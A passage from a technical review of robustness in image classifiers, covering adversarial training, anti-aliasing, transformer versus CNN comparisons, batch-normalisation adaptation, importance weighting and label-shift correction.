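Adversarial training replaces the random change with the worst one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as a minimum over the network's weights $\theta$ of a maximum over changes $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le b}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

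The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the budget $b$ limits it. Unlike the second term in stability training, this loss contains the correct label $y$, so a prediction that is stable but wrong still gets a high loss.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

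1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and move every value a small step in that direction.
3. Bring any value that has left the budget back to its limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the resulting image.

The method protects a network only if PGD finds changes that are close to the worst possible. To check this, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse changes. Their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 46% of images under their strongest attack. They also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify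 ordinary images.

Each attack step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) therefore estimates adversarial training time by multiplying the normal training time by the number of attack steps. Their ImageNet training took about six days on 53 graphics processors.

### Why worst-case training might help with random noise

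An attacker's changes look nothing like camera noise, so it isn't obvious that resisting one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues connect them by geometry. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance $d$ from a clean image. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the image in all directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters. That movement follows a normal distribution with the same $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels. The error rate in noise is the probability that it exceeds $d$:

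$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This accounts for the linear classifier in the first section, which gets 1% of images wrong in noise of 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, its nearest error is at distance 0.23. The total length of the noise does depend on the number of pixel values $n$. It is about $\sigma\sqrt n$, or $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which is 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, and the nearest error would be further off than that.

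The formula also suggests why adversarial training should reduce errors in noise more readily than training on noise protects against attacks. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would cut the error rate in this noise from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. But cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would increase the distance only to 0.31.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with its nearest errors farther from the images than predicted.

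The predicted and measured distances agree less closely for single images. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.25, and an attack aimed at one wrong class found one at 0.19. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found another at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

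The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result that needs no assumption about the boundary. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so their errors could not be much further from noisy images unless the networks also made fewer mistakes in noise.

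The link can fail for other measures of distance. A network that Mądry's team had adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, resisted small changes to every pixel but did worse in Gaussian noise than an ordinary network (78.2% accuracy against 96.9%). This is probably because the digits are nearly black and white, so a network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, but rounding doesn't correct large changes to individual pixels.

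The geometry also concerns only noise that changes each pixel independently. Ford and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities, show both large gains and large losses:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Frosted glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
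| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Fog and loss of contrast change many pixels together, and the losses there match the frequency trade-off found with noise training.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

When Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix, they also trained the same four networks adversarially. The table gives averages over these networks, with flip probabilities measured on CIFAR-10-P, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-P:

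| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Standard | Adversarial | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 5.4% | 17.3% | 5.1% |
| Error on corrupted images | 29.0% | 27.2% | 12.5% |
| Increase caused by corruption | 23.6 points | 9.9 points | 7.4 points |
| Mean flip probability | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Calibration error on corrupted images | 23.0% | 11.9% | 8.5% |

Adversarial training halved the flips and more than halved the increase in error, but the networks made so many errors on clean images that they were hardly more accurate on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100-C, the average error fell only from 55.6% to 55.2%, and two of the four networks got worse.

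A short calculation shows how stability and accuracy are related. Let $e$ be the error rate on clean images, $e'$ the error rate on altered ones, and $c$ the share of images whose prediction changes. Then

$$|e-c|\le e'\le e+c$$

If no prediction changes, $e'$ simply equals $e$, so stability is useful only if the clean predictions are good.

If a share $s$ of the images in use are corrupted like those in CIFAR-10-C and the rest are clean, the overall error is $5.4+23.6s$ percent with standard training and $17.3+9.9s$ percent with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore gives fewer errors only when $s$ exceeds about 87%.

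Ford and colleagues measured a larger gain on corrupted images, 4.6 points compared with 1.8. Their set of corruptions was slightly different, but the difference in network size may matter more. They used a network released by Mądry's team that is five times as wide as the wide residual network in the AugMix paper. If larger networks are better at learning to resist attacks, smaller ones should lose more clean accuracy when trained to do so.

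### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues combined adversarial training with a stability term. Ordinary adversarial training pushes a clean image and its attacked copy towards the same label, but it gives the network no information that these two images are more alike than any other two of that class. Adversarial logit pairing therefore also compares their class scores, or logits, $z$:

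$$J+\gamma\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(z(x_i),z(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

$J$ is the training loss on a batch of $m$ clean images $x_i$ and their attacked copies $\tilde x_i$, and $L$ measures the distance between two sets of scores. On ImageNet, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for their method, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

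In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) then attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and for 98.6% of images the network gave the wrong class that the attackers had chosen. Kannan's team accepted this result but replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased networks. The released network's loss rose and fell irregularly around some images, so gradient-based attacks needed more steps to find the errors that remained.

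In one of the original experiments, Kannan and colleagues also trained networks to give similar scores to random pairs of clean images, and this gave high accuracy under attack on two small datasets. The paired images usually came from different classes, so matching their scores could hardly have taught the networks which changes are harmless. Kannan and colleagues suspected that pairing made all the scores smaller, and on MNIST a direct penalty on large scores worked even better.

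Yet logit pairing did make predictions more stable under ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it lowered a ResNet-50's mean flip probability by 41% on Tiny ImageNet-P, a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images. The improvements covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

Ford's geometry helps explain how a network can resist random changes and still fail under attack. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 pixel values, so random noise moves it towards any given decision boundary by only about 1/111 of the noise's total length. Moving the boundary slightly farther from the picture can therefore prevent many of the errors caused by random noise, yet still leave errors that an attacker can produce with a small change. This explanation fits noise better than brightness changes or motion blur, which alter the pixels in a pattern.

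The result also limits what can be concluded from a test that Ford and colleagues proposed. They found that several failed defences had not improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, and recommended testing new defences with such noise as a quick check. A defence that fails the check is suspect, but logit pairing suggests that better behaviour under ordinary changes does not establish adversarial robustness.

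### Predicting rotations as a second task

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a loss that does not compare predictions at all. They turned each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and gave the network a second output layer to predict the angle $r$:

$$\ell(p(x),y)+\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_{r}\ell\big(p_{\text{rot}}(R_r(x)),r\big)$$

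$R_r$ rotates the image, $p_{\text{rot}}$ is the second layer's prediction, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. The program chooses the angle, so this task needs no human labels. The task is meant to make the network learn about shape, because stripes may be enough to identify a zebra but not to tell whether it is upside down.

Training with the rotation task raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 72.3% to 76.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise and 8.9 on contrast, and fell slightly only on JPEG compression. Adding the rotation task to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Attacks with 100 steps did no more damage than attacks with 20, so this defense is less likely to fail as logit pairing did.

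These results show that one change can improve both kinds of robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. It is unclear whether shape is the reason, because the layers shared by the two tasks also processed rotated copies of every image, and this extra variety may have helped.

### Matching clean and distorted images in 2026

The comparisons of adversarial and corruption robustness above date from 2018 and 2019 and use convolutional networks. They don't show whether the two kinds of robustness improve together in the larger transformers now in use. Researchers have continued to develop training methods that match a network's outputs for clean and distorted images.

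In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) use two copies of DINO, a vision transformer already trained without labels. The teacher copy stays fixed and processes clean images, while the student copy processes distorted versions of the same images. The student is trained to match the teacher's internal summary of the whole image, its internal values for each patch, and the weight each patch has in the summary. They then fine-tune the student on labelled distorted images.

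The frozen teacher avoids a weakness of stability training, in which the clean and noisy outputs can both move to reach agreement. Here, the student can match only by reproducing what the teacher computes from the clean image. On 100 ImageNet classes, this gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning the same transformer on distorted images alone:

| Distortion in training and testing | Fine-tuning only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
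|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels removed | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 80.1% | 83.9% |

Matching the summary alone produced most of the benefit, and the other two terms added at most 0.7 points. An older matching method, built on a CLIP network, scored higher on missing pixels (83.9%) but lower on noise and blur.

The advantage was sometimes much larger on new kinds of image. With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy on the tumour patches of Camelyon17 rose to 76.0% from 56.2%, which is not far above guessing between two classes. The students also outperformed fine-tuning alone when the distortion was stronger than in training. But each student was trained and tested on only one type of distortion, so the method suits a developer who knows which distortion to expect. Alexis and colleagues leave unknown and mixed distortions to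 future work.

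## Network designs and image preprocessing

Developers can also process every image before the network classifies it, so that corrupted images look more like clean ones, or change the design of the network. Neither approach requires changing the training photographs or the training objective.

### Evening out contrast

Fog and poor light squeeze an image's brightness values into a narrow range. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), a method from the 1980s, spreads them out again, one small area at a time:

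1. The program divides the image into a grid of tiles.
2. In each tile, it counts the pixels at each brightness level from 0 to 255.
3. It cuts off any count above a fixed limit and shares the surplus equally among all the levels.
4. It gives each level $v$ a new brightness $g(v)$ that depends on the share of pixels at or below it. With $h(u)$ for the adjusted count at level $u$ and $N$ for the number of pixels in the tile, $g(v)=\frac{255}{N}\sum_{u\le v}h(u)$.
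5. For each pixel, it blends the results from the nearest tiles, so that no seams appear.

The limit in step 3 matters most in plain areas. If 400 of the 1,000 pixels in a patch of sky share one level, the formula without a limit would put that level 102 steps above the one below it, and faint noise would turn into clearly visible specks. A limit of 40 pixels would reduce the gap to about 11 steps.

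Hendrycks and Dietterich took a trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it for five passes on images processed with CLAHE. Its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 74.5, with slight improvements on nearly all corruptions, and its clean error fell from 23.87% to 23.55%. The drop in mCE corresponds to about 1.7 points of plain error, so better clean accuracy explains only a small part of it. They compared it with the original network, which did not have the five extra passes, so the extra training may also have contributed to the improvement.

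### Why denoising failed

In an appendix to the same paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to denoise the images with non-local means, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels that have similar surroundings. A separate program first estimated how noisy each image was, so clean images should have passed through almost unchanged. Denoising raised mCE from 76.7 to 82.1.

They attribute this to the denoising method removing fine detail even from images without noise, so that the network had to classify slightly blurred versions of foggy or pixelated pictures. Only three of the 15 corruptions are noise, so a gain of 10 points on each of those would be canceled if the other twelve got worse by 2.5 points each. CLAHE had a further advantage because the network had been fine-tuned on its output. The paper mentions no such fine-tuning for denoising, and denoised images are a new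 shift for a network that has never trained on them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried classifying ten crops of each image, five of them mirrored, and averaging the predictions. This made ResNet-50 more accurate, but mCE improved no more than the higher accuracy would explain.

### Several scales at once

A multiscale network keeps coarse and fine versions of the image side by side in each layer, and the next layer combines them, rather than building up a view of the whole image layer by layer. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two such designs. Multigrid networks had an mCE of 73.3, and Multi-Scale Dense Networks, which also connect early layers directly to later ones, had an mCE of 73.6.

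Both networks had a clean error of 24.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's 23.9%, so clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The multigrid network did noticeably better than the other two on noise, perhaps because coarse information helps a network discount stray pixels. Neither design made predictions noticeably more stable on ImageNet-P. The evidence is weak, though, because the improvement of about 3 points is smaller than the 3.9-point gap between the ordinary ResNet-50s in this paper and the AugMix paper.

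### Feature aggregation and size

Feature aggregation means combining more of a network's inner values at each step. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its input to its output. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all the later layers in the same block, and a ResNeXt splits each block into many parallel paths and adds up their results. The last column below gives the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, which is the flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's:

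| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

Relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, falls along with mCE, so better clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain. For example, DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones.

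Relative mCE can make a poor network look better than it is, but ResNeXt-101 also beats ResNet-50 on the share of clean accuracy kept. ResNeXt-101's mCE corresponds to a plain error of about 49%, so it loses about 28 points of accuracy to corruption, compared with 37 for ResNet-50, and keeps 64% of its clean accuracy, compared with 51%.

Larger networks did better within each family. For example, a CondenseNet, a compact relative of the DenseNet, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 80.8 and a clean error of 26.3%, while a smaller version had 84.6 and 28.9%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich compared existing networks, so differences in training could explain part of the gaps.

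### One-pixel shifts

Convolutional networks are much less stable under small image changes than their design suggests. A convolution uses the same filter everywhere, so moving an object should only move the filter's responses and leave their average over the whole image unchanged. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each in two versions that differed by a single pixel in position or size, a difference people could not see. When the two versions were neighbouring crops, three networks from the PyTorch library changed their answer for 6–7% of images. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the same networks changed 18–20% of their answers, and the worst result for any network was close to 30%.

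Shifting an image can change the output of most convolutional networks because they subsample, discarding every second value at several points to save computation. In the network InceptionResNetV2, these steps together shrink the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts is sure to leave the output unchanged.

By the sampling theorem, subsampling preserves a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Otherwise, frequencies that are too high reappear as lower ones that were not in the original signal. This effect, called aliasing, makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. It may also make image corruptions more harmful, because noise contains many high frequencies and aliasing turns some of them into broad patterns.

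Azulay and Weiss found that randomly shifted crops, already part of ordinary training, protect against small shifts mainly on images that resemble the training photographs. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are close-ups of a face in the middle of the frame. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer on typical pictures like these, but it did so nearly 30% of the time on the least typical ones.

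### Blurring before subsampling

Signal processing has a standard remedy, which is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, found a way to add this to existing networks. Max pooling, a common subsampling step, takes the largest value in a small window and moves the window two places at a time. Zhang's version takes the maximum at every position, blurs the results, and only then discards every second one. In the example below, the row of numbers repeats end to end, and the blur replaces each value $b$ between neighbours $a$ and $c$ with $(a+2b+c)/4$:

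| Step | Ordinary max pooling | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Larger of each value and the next | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur | none | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 |
| Output | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Output if the input moves one place | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Without the blur, moving the input one place raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. With the blur, the average stays at 0.75, and no single value changes by more than 0.25.

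The AugMix paper, which calls this method MaxBlur pooling, reports an mCE of 73.4 and a clean error of 23.0% for a ResNet-50 that uses it, compared with 80.6 and 23.9% for a standard ResNet-50. This comparison overstates the benefit because Hendrycks and colleagues trained the standard network themselves but used a released MaxBlur network. Zhang compared the same design with an ordinary ResNet-50 that had an mCE of 76.4, so the improvement was only 3 points.

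In Zhang's tests, blurring cut the plain error rate on corrupted images by 2.4 points, from 60.6% to 58.1%. Clean error also fell by 0.9 points, so about 1.5 points of the improvement came from greater robustness to corruption. Blurring helped on 13 of the 15 corruptions, most of all on noise and pixelation, which add the kind of fine detail that causes aliasing. Predictions on ImageNet-P flipped in 6.9% of cases instead of 7.9%. The widest blur added a modest 12.3% to the running time of a small VGG network.

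### Why blurring is only a partial cure

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions. They blame the thresholds between a network's layers. For example, after a wider blur and subsampling, a row containing a single 1 becomes 0, 4, 4, 0, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if the 1 starts one place to the left. Both results add up to 8, as they should, but if the next layer discards everything below 5, the first is left with nothing and the second with only its 6.

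A network without subsampling avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 that gave the same answers wherever the object was in the image. Its accuracy was about 80%, the same as that of a similar network with subsampling. On larger images, leaving out subsampling takes too much computation.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) offers a method that needs less computation, called adaptive polyphase sampling. The program keeps whichever set of values is largest overall, rather than always keeping the same positions. In the example above, it would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. In the tests, pixels shifted off one side of the picture reappeared on the other, whereas a moving camera brings new content into view. Adding a slight blur still improved accuracy, so blurring seems to help a network in ways beyond making it less sensitive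 to shifts.

### Transformers and convolutional networks with the same training

Early reports that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks often compared a large transformer with a small convolutional network, trained on different data and with a different training recipe (optimisation settings and data augmentation). In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) matched the networks more closely. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes.

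| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, most robust recipe found | 75.7% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 |

The paper labels the last column mCE, but ordinary ResNet-50s score between 75 and 81 on that scale, so these are probably plain error rates. A better recipe closed more than half of the gap. The rest remained even when ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's predictions, and Bai and colleagues credited it to the transformer's self-attention. (They found no such gap in adversarial robustness. After adversarial training, the two networks resisted attacks equally well once ResNet-50 used the same smooth activation function as DeiT-S.)

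Training two networks with the same recipe can still put one at a disadvantage. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) argues that cutting DeiT-S's training from 300 passes to 100 and removing some of its augmentation makes it perform well below its best. It compares networks under their own standard recipes, which is more useful to someone choosing a network but cannot separate the effects of design and training. Bai and colleagues also ran the full recipe, and DeiT-S's error fell from 48.0 to 42.8. The gain from longer training was therefore about as large as the remaining gap between the designs.

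Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, used the 300-pass recipe for every network and asked which part of the transformer was responsible. They started from ResNets in which each filter processes only one channel, which makes large filters affordable, and borrowed features of transformers other than attention. These are the results for the best of their four versions, in which each row adds to the one before:

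| Network | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 |
| Modified ResNet | 79.7% | 47.9 |
| First layer reads separate 16 × 16 patches | 77.9% | 43.9 |
| Filters of 11 × 11 | 78.0% | 43.7 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers | 79.2% | 40.9 |

The other three versions scored between 41.6 and 42.3, so all four, without using any attention, did at least slightly better than the transformer. Reading the image in patches brought the largest gain in every version. This is hard to reconcile with the view that aliasing is the main weakness, because the patch layer moves 16 pixels at a time, which should increase aliasing.

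Wang and colleagues disprove the claim that robustness to corruption requires attention. Their evidence that their networks beat DeiT-S is weaker, because they chose where to place the remaining layers after comparing results and did not look for similar improvements to the transformer. At a larger size, three of the four designs beat the transformer DeiT-B and one did slightly worse, but these networks used a different recipe. All these scores benefit from augmentation that draws on AutoAugment's operations, which include contrast and brightness changes, so the scores are not comparable with AugMix's.

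*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measured how much networks use robust image features, and ranked three vision transformers above the convolutional networks it tested. It found no correlation between robustness and the number of weights. This is compatible with the gain from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101, because those are two sizes of one design. The ranking is evidence about design only if the networks were trained the same way.

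On *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted Tamil handwriting, the convolutional network ConvNeXt had the lowest mCE, at 0.75 relative to a VGG baseline of 1. The transformer Swin was second with 0.83, ahead of the seven other convolutional networks tested. The compact MnasNet was last with 1.85, although it classified more than 97% of clean characters correctly. Handwritten characters have little texture or background, so the ranking could differ for photographs.

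## Adapting with unlabelled test data or several training domains

Data augmentation, new training objectives and better network designs prepare a network for shifts that the developer has not seen. Often the developer has some information about the shift. A hospital may have thousands of unlabelled X-rays from its new scanner, and a wildlife project may have labelled pictures from several sites. Methods that use such information differ in what they need and when they need it:

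| Method | What it does | What it needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating batch statistics | Corrects the scaling inside the network | Unlabelled test images | After training |
| Importance weighting | Gives more weight to training images that resemble the test images | Unlabelled test images | Before training |
| Label-shift correction | Estimates the new class frequencies | Unlabelled test images and the classifier's error rates | After training |
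| Domain-adversarial training | Makes training and test images look alike to the network | Unlabelled test images | During training |
| Invariant risk minimisation, group robust optimisation | Compares several sources of training data | Labelled images from each source | During training |
| Test-time training | Adjusts the network to each test image | The test image, and a second task learned in training | At each prediction |

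### How a corruption upsets batch normalisation

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. For each filter, the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from the output $z$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies two learned weights, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad y=\gamma\,\hat z+\beta$$

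During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values computed from the training images, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others.

A corruption can make both the stored mean and the stored variance wrong. Suppose they are 0 and 1, but in fog the filter's outputs have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The layer still subtracts 0 and divides by 1, so $\hat z$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, although the later layers were trained on values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In many networks, the next step discards negative values. If the values follow a bell curve, that step now keeps 84% of them instead of 50%. The same can happen at every filter in every normalisation layer.

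The repair is to recompute the mean and variance on unlabelled test images. In the example, $(z-0.5)/0.5$ then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) called this method AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesised that a network's weights hold what it has learned about the classes, while the stored statistics reflect where the images came from. To check this, they took batches of 64 images from two collections with the same classes. A linear classifier separated the two collections' batches almost perfectly using only the means and variances in one layer.

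AdaBN brought small gains on Office-31, a set of 4,652 pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a better camera. It raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7% over the six ways of training on one source and testing on another. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points when training on Amazon pictures and testing on webcam pictures, but fell by half a point in the opposite direction.

### Gains on ImageNet-C

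The gains on corrupted images are much larger. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of a ResNet-50 separately for each corruption and severity. The network's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when they used all the test images.

With only a few images, the new estimates are unreliable, so they blended them with the stored ones. For $n$ test images with mean $\mu_t$ and a stored mean $\mu_s$, the layer uses

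$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

and blends the variances in the same way. $N$ sets how many test images the stored values count for. These are the mCE scores of ResNet-50, which scores 76.7 without adaptation:

| Test images per batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
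| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 |

A single test image helps if the stored statistics keep 16/17 of the weight, but if they keep only half, the network does worse than AlexNet. Using more than about 32 images adds little. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found much the same in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

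This result qualifies the explanation that corruptions destroy the cues a network depends on. ResNet-50 loses about 37 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, and full adaptation recovers 11.5 of them without changing any of the filters. So nearly a third of the loss came from bad scaling of cues that were still in the image. Schneider and colleagues' claim that changes in the means and variances mostly explain the loss seems too strong, since adaptation leaves about 25 points unrecovered.

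Adaptation also helps models trained with augmentation. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0, but barely changed that of a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 before, 51.6 after). Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately, so they have no stored statistics to adapt.

This adaptation assumes that the test images share one systematic change. On ObjectNet, where viewpoints and backgrounds vary from picture to picture, it lowered the error only from 78.2% to 76.0%, and on ImageNetV2 it did not help. Scores with and without adaptation also measure different things, because the usual ImageNet-C test allows a network to use only one image at a time. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

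### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is an older method for covariate shift. It multiplies each training loss by the density ratio $q/p$ from the first section, which turns an average over training data into an estimate of the risk under $Q$. Under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on the image:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

In practice the developer has to estimate the ratio from unlabelled images of both kinds, which is hard when each image has thousands of pixel values.

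Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that, with enough data, this ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to express the true rule. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights move its errors to where test data are rare. A model that can express the true rule does not need the weights, because ordinary training finds the rule if there are enough data.

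Weighting cannot help with kinds of input that are missing from the training data. If no training image shows a night scene, there are no night images to weight. Kinds of input that are rare in training are also a problem. If 100 of 10,000 training images show night scenes but half of the test images do, each night image gets a weight of 50 and each day image a weight of about 0.5. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted average is then only as precise as an unweighted average of about 400 images.

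Importance weighting can also lose its effect as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often a network predicted "dog".

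The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training image, so it doesn't have to fit some images worse to fit others better. Earlier theory covers the simplest case, a linear classifier that can separate the two classes perfectly. Long training moves its boundary towards the one that lies furthest from the nearest examples, which depends on the examples' positions and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal account of the effect along these lines.

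Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of weighting with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network. Batch normalisation also preserved some of it, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A developer who chooses the L2 penalty for other reasons therefore also changes the strength of the correction. Removing images of one class from the training set did change the predictions, so resampling may work better than weighting. The experiments gave all images in a class the same weight, as one would for label shift. They do not directly test weights that vary from image to image, though the same argument should apply.

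### Correcting for new class frequencies

Label shift is easier to correct because the developer has to estimate only one number per class. Under label shift, a classifier's error rates within each class stay the same. Lipton and colleagues therefore estimate these numbers from the error rates, measured on held-out training data, and the share of unlabelled test images that the classifier assigns to each class.

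Take their pneumonia detector, which trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease and which flags 5% of patients in January. Suppose, as an invented addition, that it flags 50% of patients with pneumonia and 0.05% of those without. In the training data it then flags about 0.1% of all patients, as it should. If $r$ is the new rate of pneumonia, then

$$0.05=0.5\,r+0.0005\,(1-r)\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{0.05-0.0005}{0.5-0.0005}\approx 9.9\%$$

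The true rate is nearly twice the share of patients flagged. With more classes, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations. Let $C$ be the confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of held-out images that belong to class $j$ and get the prediction $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of test images that get the prediction $i$. The ratios $w$ of new to old class frequencies are

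$$w=C^{-1}\mu$$

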